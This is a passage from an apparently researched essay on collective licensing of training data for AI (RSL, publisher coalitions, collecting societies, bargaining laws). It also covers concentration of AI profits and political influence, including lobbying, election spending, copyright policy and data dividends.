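The most ambitious attempt to apply the songwriters' model to the web is Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which is both a technical standard and an organisation. The standard lets a website publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read. A robots.txt file can only allow or block a crawler, whereas RSL terms can allow one use, forbid another and charge for a third. According to *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, the RSL Collective's evidence to a House of Lords committee, owners can set different rules for training, AI summaries and ordinary search, for commercial and educational users, and for different countries.

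When the standard came out, RSL Collective (2025) emphasised that a site could stay in search results while refusing to appear in AI answers. Like robots.txt rules, these terms are voluntary, and Digiday points out that they have no real enforcement. Cloudflare and two similar companies have agreed to use the terms when they check crawlers, which could turn some of the terms into actual blocks.

In April 2026 the head of partnerships at the organisation, now the Internet Licensing Collective, told WAN-IFRA that members could join one month and leave the next, and could still sign their own deals. It charges no membership fee, but keeps part of the money it collects to cover its costs, as ASCAP does. It had more than 3,000 members by its launch in November 2026, according to the press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026).

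Yahoo is the collective's first licensee. It pays one fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. Neither side has published the amount, but the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that it depends on "demand-side revenue". In advertising, the demand side is the advertisers, so this probably means what they spend on Scout.

Leeds also said that the percentage rises as revenue grows. For example, if a licensee paid 5 per cent on revenue of $10 million and 10 per cent on revenue of $100 million, its fee would rise from $500,000 to $10 million, twenty times as much on ten times the revenue. A new company would therefore pay little until its revenue grew.

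The collective then divides the money among its members. Each member's share depends on whether Scout fetched its content, based an answer on it or displayed it, and on whether Scout credited the publisher. In Guaglione's example, checking a fact against an article might earn a publisher less than showing detailed election results with a credit to the Associated Press.

For example, suppose a credited display counts for four points, a fact check counts for one, and the pool is $1 million. A publisher with 10,000 displays has 40,000 points and another with 10,000 fact checks has 10,000, so they receive $800,000 and $200,000. If a third publisher with 10,000 displays joins, the first publisher's share falls to about $444,000. New members enlarge the pool only if they help Scout earn more or allow the collective to negotiate a higher percentage.

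This rule pays for visible use, which may differ from the contribution that the Shapley value is meant to measure, since a single checked fact can keep an answer from being wrong. But a long display is more likely to replace a visit to the publisher's site, so paying more for it partly compensates publishers for lost readers. The rule also requires only a record of what Scout did, with no retraining.

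Yahoo's deal is weak evidence that major AI developers will accept collective licensing. Yahoo is also a publisher, it helped develop the RSL standard, and WAN-IFRA listed it among the publishers the collective represents. No major model developer had signed when the collective launched. One obvious reason is that developers can already license the content they most want directly from its members. The Associated Press, People Inc. and Reddit belong to the collective but also have their own contracts with AI companies. Meta also dealt directly with Condé Nast, in an agreement Davies reported in the same month as the Yahoo deal.

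### Publishers' coalitions

Some publishers coordinate on standards without selling anything together. The Guardian, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 others joined in October, including *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and *The Economist*. Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette, is an associate member.

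SPUR is developing shared technical standards and a framework for licences, but it does not negotiate prices. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, notes that members can pursue their own deals. This limits SPUR's exposure to competition law, but it also means that developers don't have to negotiate, because there is no joint offer. A shared way of counting uses could still help a publisher compare two offers or check a developer's reports.

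*The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that most major British news publishers have received confidential proposals from Google that cover training, grounding and Google's AI Mode. At industry events, publishers agree that they should unite, but many then sign in private. One adviser to publishers told Ponsford that Google's strategy was to "divide and rule", because a publisher that refuses sees its competitors get the cash and a little extra traffic.

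The archive example follows the same pattern. An owner who sells early while the other holds out gets 15 instead of 10, and the other can then get only 5. If both sell early, each gets 5. Selling early never pays less than holding out and sometimes pays more, so both owners are likely to end up with 5.

Google can also wait longer than publishers for a deal. Ponsford reports that Google's sites had 36 billion page views in Britain in April 2026, more than the next 24 largest website publishers combined. A newspaper that loses its place in Google's results could lose much of its audience, while Google would lose one of its many sources.

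Denmark's publishers have been more united. Their collecting society, DPCMO, was founded in 2021 and represents almost all the country's news organisations, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the short extracts in search results, although it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It has no contract with OpenAI, and no Danish news organisation has signed one on its own.

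In theory, the Danish publishers have a strong bargaining position with OpenAI because they act together and write in a small language. In neighbouring Norway, publishers' material clearly improved a language model. But Karen Rønde, chief executive of DPCMO, which represents the Danish publishers, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on their work and refuses to pay. DPCMO offered mediation and arbitration, which are voluntary, and then sued OpenAI in February 2026. Acting together gave the publishers control over new articles, but not over the copies OpenAI already had.

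The Reuters Institute also quotes Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google employee, who says OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. If he is right, OpenAI may prefer a deal with the largest publisher alone to one with a group that includes every publisher.

### Collecting societies

DPCMO is a form of collecting society, a much older type of organisation. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains that owners assign their rights to a collecting society, which then grants licences in its own name. An agent, by contrast, arranges deals for owners who keep their rights. The society has to share out royalties fairly, and according to actual use where measuring it is affordable. Owners who have assigned their rights cannot easily undercut the society, which partly solves the problem of members leaving.

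For books, newspapers and images, collecting societies have mostly handled uses that individual owners could not practically license, such as photocopying in schools. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, call this the secondary market, as opposed to the sale of the works themselves. Like photocopying, AI training involves very many owners and a small payment to each. However, a model's output may compete with an author's next book, which a photocopied chapter rarely does.

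Music societies have moved faster. In September 2024 GEMA, the German society that later won the Munich cases, offered AI music companies a licence for 30 per cent of their net income from generated music. OpenAI and Suno did not accept GEMA's terms, and GEMA sued both. In 2025 the Swedish society STIM granted its own AI licence to Songfox, a start-up. Established developers seem to take a collecting society's offer seriously only when a court might stop them from using the music.

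In April 2025, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was working with societies for authors and publishers to prepare a licence for training AI models on published text. The government had not yet decided whether to change copyright law, and a developer that expected a new exception to let it train for free had little reason to pay before the decision.

### Writers, actors and data workers

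American screenwriters and actors are employees, so they can bargain collectively without a new antitrust exemption. Their unions signed the first major contracts on generative AI in 2023, after strikes of 148 and 118 days. Both contracts ran until 2026.

The writers' contract prevented studios from treating AI text as a writer's work, which protected credits and pay. It also required studios to tell writers if material they gave them came from AI. The two sides did not agree on a price for training, and the Writers Guild only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful. The actors' contract required consent and payment for digital replicas of particular performers, but set no general fee for training on old performances.

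The studios negotiated because they needed new scripts and new performances, and a strike stopped production. A lab had no reason to take part, since it did not employ the writers and the studios normally owned the copyright in the scripts. A lab that wanted to license a studio's archive would negotiate with the studio, and writers could get a share only if their contract with the studio provided for it.

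Data workers are even further removed from the companies that use their work. In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, mostly through outsourcing companies. A union at Sama, for example, could have bargained with Sama but could not have obliged OpenAI to raise the $12.50 an hour it paid Sama.

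Workers can raise their pay without formal bargaining by putting pressure on the final customer. American contractors who rated Google's search results campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union, and in early 2023 their employer, Appen, raised pay from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. More than 200 raters who worked on Google's AI products through another contractor, GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in 2025 while some of them were trying to organise. Google said they were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. This kind of leverage is limited because a customer can move the work to another supplier, perhaps in another country.

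### Laws that make platforms bargain

Governments have tried to give publishers the bargaining power they lack. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, passed in 2021, allows the government to designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. Each side has a reason to make a moderate offer, since an extreme one is likely to lose.

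Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week while parliament was considering the code, and restored it after the government agreed to changes. Google and Facebook then signed contracts worth about US$150 million a year combined. The government never designated either company, so the threat of arbitration was enough. But the contracts could end if that threat weakened, and in March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its own, reportedly worth A$70 million a year. The government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, and to charge less to those that paid publishers.

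Canada's Online News Act of 2023 applied to platforms that made news available, so a platform could avoid it by removing news. Meta did this in August 2023. Data from Similarweb, which tracks online traffic, showed Canadians spending about as much time on Facebook in the following weeks as before. In Nash's terms, Meta's gain from a deal was close to zero, and publishers lost the readers that Facebook had sent them.

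Google also threatened to remove news links but then agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The government had estimated that its rules would bring in about C$172 million from Google. People use search engines to find things out, so removing news would make Google's product worse. Whether AI developers would pay probably also depends on how much worse their products would be without the content. A chatbot that could not answer questions about current events might lose customers to one that could, but losing news would hardly affect a coding assistant.

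Canada's method of sharing the money also differs from the Internet Licensing Collective's. Private broadcasters can receive at most 30 per cent and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, at most 7 per cent. Payments within each group depend mainly on the hours that journalists work. This directs money to news production, and a publisher cannot increase its share by attracting more clicks. It also means that an hour spent on an investigation earns the same amount as an hour spent rewriting a press release.

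In December 2025, a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed replacing negotiation with a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from the resulting AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed body, but would owe nothing until they started to sell a product. A new non-profit organisation would collect the royalties and share them among owners, including those who did not belong to a copyright society but had registered their works.

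The plan closely resembles Peukert's statutory licence. The committee published it for public comment, and parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before developers owed anything. India's software industry association, Nasscom, dissented and favoured letting developers train for free unless owners opt out. Large developers would have to pay or leave one of their biggest markets, which gives India far more bargaining power than a group of publishers has. They might leave a smaller country rather than pay.

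A compulsory licence for streamed music already works in the United States. The MLC, a non-profit organisation created under a 2018 law, collects royalties for songwriters from services such as Spotify and Apple Music. It has processed more than $3 billion since 2021 and covers over 45 million works. This suggests that royalties for AI training could be administered at a similar scale, but dividing them would be harder because no developer knows how much each training document contributed to a model, whereas streaming services can count how often they play each song.

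### Objections

**Payments may be too small to matter.** The consultancy Mather's highest estimate of what collective licensing could bring was 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. At OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $38 billion a year, or roughly $110 per American, or less than $5 per person worldwide. Actual payments are far lower. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that small and medium-sized sites in Google's trial received payments worth less than 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue, which is under $500 for a site that earned $500,000 from advertising.

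This is a good objection to paying everyone for everyday data, but it is weaker against funds for particular kinds of work. Even $1 billion a year, divided among a few tens of thousands of journalists, would pay for many jobs. Vincent and colleagues can also reply that reporting duties and limits on use are worth something even to members who receive no money.

**Large members may keep the gains.** A collective that lets members sell separately is most likely to lose its most valuable ones. Direct contracts worth up to $50 million a year go mostly to the largest publishing groups (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At $0.001 a page, a site would need a million paid page visits to earn $1,000. Google is testing a programme meant to pay publishers according to the value of their content, though some critics are sceptical (Davies and Guaglione,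 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). One early participant earns more than $1 million a year from it, so payments within a single scheme can vary widely.

A similar problem arises within each member. Reddit belongs to the Internet Licensing Collective, but the people who write Reddit's posts do not. The legal paper on European licences that Rijo summarised considers a levy on AI companies instead, because lawmakers could direct the proceeds to authors. Canada's caps show that a law can also stop one group from taking most of the money. A voluntary collective would struggle to impose caps, since members who lost from them could leave.

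Small developers may not be able to pay. Google can easily afford a flat fee of millions of dollars, but a university laboratory cannot. Percentage fees largely avoid this problem, and Leeds presents the collective's rising scale as a way to let newcomers in. Under India's plan, developers also pay nothing until a product goes on sale. Both are much easier for small companies to afford than the private contracts that large developers sign now.

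Collective bargaining is harder to apply to downloadable models. A developer that gives away its weights may earn nothing from them, so a royalty based on its revenue could raise no money, even if hundreds of hosting companies earn money from the model. A collective could charge the hosts, but each host would have to know what the model was trained on, and many are outside the collective's reach. If the collective charged developers a minimum fee instead, some would stop publishing weights, and users would lose models that help keep prices down.

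**Collective sales may harm people who do not take part.** The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that individual data rights overlook the main effect of data, which is to let companies draw conclusions about whole populations. *Too Much Data* models how this affects prices. If a data union sells its members' medical records, the buyer also learns about similar people who never joined. RadicalxChange's right to opt out would not protect them. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to govern data, which would give non-members a say they cannot get through a union contract.

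**Charging for information could reduce how much of it is public.** Researchers, libraries and commercial crawlers often reach a website in the same way, so a site that blocks one may block them all. Vincent and colleagues reply that fully public information mostly helps whoever has the money to exploit it. They would let representatives release information gradually, and they suggest open licences that exclude only the market leaders. Such a licence would keep a text free for most people, but a large developer might still get the content indirectly from a small company that had lawfully trained on it.

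RSL's separate terms for educational and non-commercial users are another way to limit the damage, if a website can tell who is visiting. They don't help members whose work is already free to reuse. Wikipedia is on the collective's list of supporters, but its licence lets anyone reuse its articles, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. A developer that accepts those conditions would be paying mainly for a convenient data feed.

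## Concentrated returns and political influence over AI

Most of the arrangements in the previous section need government action, such as an exemption from competition law or a compulsory licence. The companies that would have to pay can lobby the same government, and have far more money to do so than most contributors. Several writers argue that this imbalance will grow as AI improves, until people who supply work or data have little say over AI.

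### From returns to power

One argument is that the returns from AI go to a few companies, which spend some of the money on politics. Governments come to rely on these companies for tax revenue, investment and defence, so they find it harder to refuse them. As AI takes over more of the work, people also lose the power that came from being able to withhold their labour or data.

Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make almost everyone good at finding and interpreting public information, so that the remaining advantage is capital. If a published paper pointed to a better battery material, for example, thousands of people with good AI might spot the opportunity, but only a company that could pay for a factory would profit. Investors would then do best by pooling their money and letting a few managers, human or AI, decide how to use it. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital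 singularity". They also fear that the winners would tend to be careless, because companies that ignored safety would grow fastest.

This is a forecast, and economists have not settled whether larger pools of capital earn better returns. The biggest spenders on AI development have so far made large losses.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and can remove a government through votes or revolt. AI that replaced most workers would take away the first reason. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain little from good schools, and people without an income would find it harder to make demands. Drago and Laine expect the change to show up in government accounts. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the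 OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

The United States is far from that point. If Nvidia had paid the full 21 per cent federal rate on its operating profit for the year to January 2026, the tax would have been about $27 billion, or half a per cent of federal revenue. At the pace of its most recent quarter, the share would be a little over 1 per cent.

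*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because both need people to run them. Police officers can refuse an order, officials use their own judgement, and tax collection depends on most people cooperating. If AI did these jobs, elections could continue while the other checks disappeared. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that replaced its staff with AI would undercut one that did not, and could then spend its profits on persuading lawmakers and the public to allow more replacement.

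Data contributors already face a small version of this problem. A novelist whose books a developer has already copied can't threaten to withhold them, but she still votes, pays taxes and can refuse to write more. She has lost one of several sources of influence, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing nearly all of theirs.

Other writers consider the outcome less likely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls the collapse of democratic institutions a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. Governments could also act while they still depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because a state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind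 its rivals.

### What oil states can show

Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, rely on a comparison with rentier states, which fund themselves with income from oil or another resource instead of taxing their citizens. The theory is that people who pay little tax demand less of their rulers, and that rulers can use the resource income to buy support or pay for repression.

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, though the link varies considerably between regions and institutions. This does not prove that oil is the cause, since a badly run country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) addressed this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back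 to 1800. It found no general evidence that growing reliance on resources made countries more authoritarian, and many of its estimates pointed slightly the other way. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) also found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three common measures of democracy.

Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the relationship between oil and democratisation changed around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as the larger producers. Andersen and Ross think the cause was a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s, which shifted most of the profit from oil from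 a handful of Western companies to governments.

AI profits currently go to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, so if Andersen and Ross are right, the rentier problem should appear only when governments start to depend on AI revenue. But private control of oil had its own dangers. After Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister responsible. Critics of AI companies now fear something closer to this than to the rentier problem, but a study of whether oil-rich dictatorships become democracies would hardly detect such interference.

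The evidence is more reassuring for countries that were already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti, in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that found oil with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Most became less democratic in the long run, but those with strong democracies beforehand did not.

Brazil provides a cleaner test because mayors can't influence how much their towns receive in offshore oil royalties. A fixed formula divides the money according to each town's population and position on the coast. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election, mainly where institutions were weak. In those places it went into public jobs, administration and campaigns. The researchers expected no such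 effect where courts, councils and auditors could check the mayor.

Oil can easily be blamed for older problems, as in Guyana. A few years after ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, the government delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept defeat. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) traces the crisis to ethnic divisions, winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy. The study covers one country early in its oil boom, so oil could still do damage later.

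These results suggest that a rich democracy could receive a lot of AI revenue without becoming authoritarian. But Drago and Laine reasonably argue that AI might replace the judges, auditors and police officers who make institutions strong, which oil never did. No oil state has tested the effect of replacing them. Their own example also shows that much depends on rulers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but by 2010 deaths among young children had fallen to 9 per thousand births in Oman and only to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

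The comparison with oil states also fails for most countries. Oil deposits can't be moved abroad, so a government can eventually demand a larger share of the profit. Most leading AI developers are American, and a country that only buys their services is more like an oil importer than like Saudi Arabia. It could lose jobs to AI and collect little tax from the companies that profit.

### Lobbying and election spending

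AI companies have sharply increased their spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The older technology companies still spend more each. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as usual, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

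Election spending has grown faster. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The money went to two rival political networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. A national law could affect data contributors, though the dispute is not mainly about paying them. For example, California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data,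 and a broad federal law might override that requirement.

The results were poor for both networks. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats and that most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Their biggest general election bet was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

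The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became more cautious. Shortly before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in that election.

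A super PAC's win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it can improve its record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI networks. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million in spending backed losing candidates.

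Money can influence politics without changing an election result. White points out that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a member of Congress dropped a bill after watching the Bores campaign, the election figures wouldn't show it. Money can also buy time with politicians. In 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the office knew that the visitors were donors. This is good evidence that donors get more access, but it doesn't show that anyone voted differently.

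The full $180 million is small for companies of this size, equal to about 15 hours of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. If money reliably bought policy, they would have reason to spend much more. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) raised the same puzzle about American businesses in general, and concluded that donations look more like a way of taking part in politics than an investment. But the study predates super PACs, and the AI companies may only be starting to spend.

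Congress has not done everything the industry asked. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, which many technology companies wanted and Anthropic opposed. Five months later, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It is hard to tell whether lobbying, donations or his own views led to the order, since he had supported the industry's position all along.

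### How governments have ruled on copyright

Governments face a similar set of arguments about whether developers should pay for training data, and they have reached different answers.

| Government | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2018 | Allows most unpaid copying for data analysis | Encouraging new technology |
| United States, since 2025 | Supports unpaid training | Competition with China |
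| Britain, 2024–26 | Proposed an exception with an opt-out, then stopped favouring it | Growth and legal certainty, then creators' objections |
| Australia, 2025 | Refused to create an exception | Protecting creators |
| India, 2025 | Official committee proposed compulsory payment | Paying creators while keeping works available |

Japan changed its copyright law years before ChatGPT, so a government can favour developers without pressure from today's AI companies. The American position suggests influence more strongly. Trump argued in July 2025 that developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, and that China would not make its developers pay. His administration later supported OpenAI in court. OpenAI had made a similar argument about China to the White House that March, but officials worried about China might have reached this view without OpenAI's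 help.

In May 2025, the White House fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, a day after the Office published a report questioning some of the AI developers' fair use arguments. Because of the timing, many people suspected that the report led to her firing. But Trump had also fired her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days earlier, so the report may not have been the reason.

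#### The British campaign

Britain is the clearest case of contributors changing a government's mind. In December 2024 the government said it favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. More than a thousand musicians released a silent album in protest, and newspapers ran the same front page on the same day. The film director Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed requiring developers to disclose which works they had used. The Lords repeatedly backed her proposal, but the elected House of Commons rejected it each time. The law passed in June 2025 only required ministers to report on the subject.

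About 3 per cent of respondents to the government's consultation supported its preferred option, while 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. People who answer such consultations are not typical of the public, but the result made it hard to claim that the plan was a compromise. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged the government to rule out the exception and promote licensing instead. Later that month the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

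This victory kept the copyright law that British authors already had, but it did not require developers to pay or disclose anything. Developers could also still train models abroad and offer them to British users, as Getty's case against the maker of an image generator had shown.

The Australian creators' campaign succeeded partly because they were defending existing law while developers needed a new one, and it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. In the United States, a favourable court ruling on fair use would be enough for developers, and contributors would then have to persuade Congress to change the law.

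The campaign also had unusually good organisers. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little to lose. If free training is worth $200 million to each of five developers and costs a million contributors $1,500 each, the contributors lose more in total than the developers gain. But each contributor has much less at stake than a developer, and would benefit from a campaign whether or not she joined it. British newspapers, record labels and famous musicians had large individual stakes and could reach the public. Forum users have neither advantage, and nobody ran a comparable campaign for them.

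#### Promises of investment

Companies that plan to spend billions on data centres can offer to build them in a friendlier country. Scott Farquhar, who chaired Australia's technology industry association, argued in 2025 that a copyright exception could bring in billions of dollars of foreign investment. The Australian government refused the exception. American companies promised Britain £31 billion of investment in September 2025, six months before the government gave up its preferred copyright option. India's committee published its plan for compulsory royalties in the same week that Microsoft and Amazon announced more than $50 billion of investment there.

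Investment did not settle copyright policy in these three cases, at least in public. One reason is that a developer can train a model in Texas and sell it in Sydney, so copyright law affects where companies train models more than where they sell them. Data centres also depend on electricity, land and customers. A government whose country has many customers can therefore refuse a developer's requests more safely than one whose country offers only a site for a data centre.

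Pressure from the companies' home government may be more effective. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy on AI companies would fall on many of the same firms, though the Canadian tax was unrelated to training data.

### A data dividend

One proposal for spreading both money and influence is a data dividend, a regular payment to everyone whose data helps technology companies earn money. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested one in 2019. The payments would currently be small. If AI companies had annual revenue of $100 billion and paid out 15 to 35 per cent of it, the share Mather Economics estimated for collective licensing, each of the world's 8.2 billion people would receive about $2 to $4 a year. By comparison, the typical American user surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued AI at more than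 $11 a month.

Paying every American $1,000 a year would take about $345 billion. If AI companies paid out 35 per cent of their revenue, they would have to earn nearly $1 trillion a year to cover this, with nothing left for anyone outside the United States. The $15–35 billion would come to $15,000 to $35,000 each if it were split among a million working writers, artists and journalists.

The pooled fund could give contributors influence over developers that a few dollars each would not. If a contributors' organisation kept 1 per cent of the fund for lobbying and legal costs, it would have $150–350 million a year, roughly what the AI industry gave to political groups for the 2026 elections.

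Seats on a developer's board would give contributors a different kind of influence, but they could always be outvoted if they held only a minority of seats. German workers have long held seats on the boards that supervise their employers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies on either side of a 1994 rule change and found that giving workers a third of the seats had little effect on wages. Seats might still give contributors early warning of what a developer planned to do with their work.

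The right to refuse is probably worth more than either when the developer can't easily replace the data. In Nash's terms, it worsens the developer's outside option, and it lets contributors demand limits on use as well as money. Danish publishers can still refuse access to future news, but a Reddit user can't withdraw enough posts to affect a developer. That user may have more power as a voter. The November 2026 ballot measures let voters refuse developers land and electricity, which they can't copy, although a developer can usually try another town.

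### Other remedies

A tax on AI companies avoids having to work out whose data mattered, and the proceeds could support journalism or people who lose their jobs. A tax on profits would currently raise little from developers that make losses, but a 3 per cent tax on revenue would raise about $3 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic at their recent sales. Vincent and colleagues consider such measures insufficient, because the labs have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate. They also think taxes alone would not give people a reason to produce new local information. Research on oil also suggests that a government that depends on AI revenue would have a reason to protect the companies that supply it.

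The American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, which makes public stakes in other technology companies easier to imagine. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the price of its November share sale, or about $220 per American. Paying out 4 per cent of the stake's value each year would give each person about $9. Unlike a fixed royalty, shares would let the public gain if AI profits became enormous. But a government that owned part of a developer would lose money whenever a court ordered the developer to pay damages to authors, and it might let that affect its copyright policy.

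Alaska shows what the public can expect from such a fund. It has paid residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, but politicians decide the amount. The payment fell from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Competition policy, such as blocking mergers or preventing cloud companies from favouring their own models, would reduce the profits that any one company could spend on politics. More labs would also mean more buyers for the same archives. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition leads companies to replace people, because each fears that its rivals will do it first. Breaking up a dominant developer could therefore spread power more widely while speeding up the replacement of workers.

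Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, propose open models that volunteers build from content they choose to give, much as people write Wikipedia. They argue that profit-seeking companies can't be trusted to keep public-spirited promises, and point to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The Common Pile experiments show that a useful model can be trained on freely licensed text, though one weaker than the best commercial models. Vincent and colleagues object that open models won't spread power if commercial ones stay ahead, or if only rich organisations can afford to run them. Volunteers could also end up improving the products of the companies they wanted an alternative to, as Wikipedia's editors have.

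### Whether users and rivals already limit concentration

One objection to the whole argument is that users seem to receive most of the benefit from AI and that developers compete hard on price. If developers keep only a small part of the surplus, there is less concentration to worry about.

However, consumer surplus gives users little political power, because they cannot pool the $116 billion that Americans gained in 2025 and spend it on a campaign. Developers can spend their revenue and their investors' money this way. The November 2026 election results also suggest that users are not grateful enough to vote in the industry's favor. They might still oppose a royalty at Peukert's ideal rate, which would double the price of AI.

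Competition between developers limits their political power on some questions. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive gave money to rival election networks, and Anthropic opposed the freeze on state AI laws. Chipmakers' interests also differ from developers', because Nvidia gains from having many customers and would lose if one lab dominated. A single company with all the industry's money would not face this opposition.

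OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are rivals, but all four have argued that training on protected works without payment is lawful, and a ruling for one would help the others. Anthropic's support for stronger safety laws therefore does not help authors who want to be paid for the use of their work.
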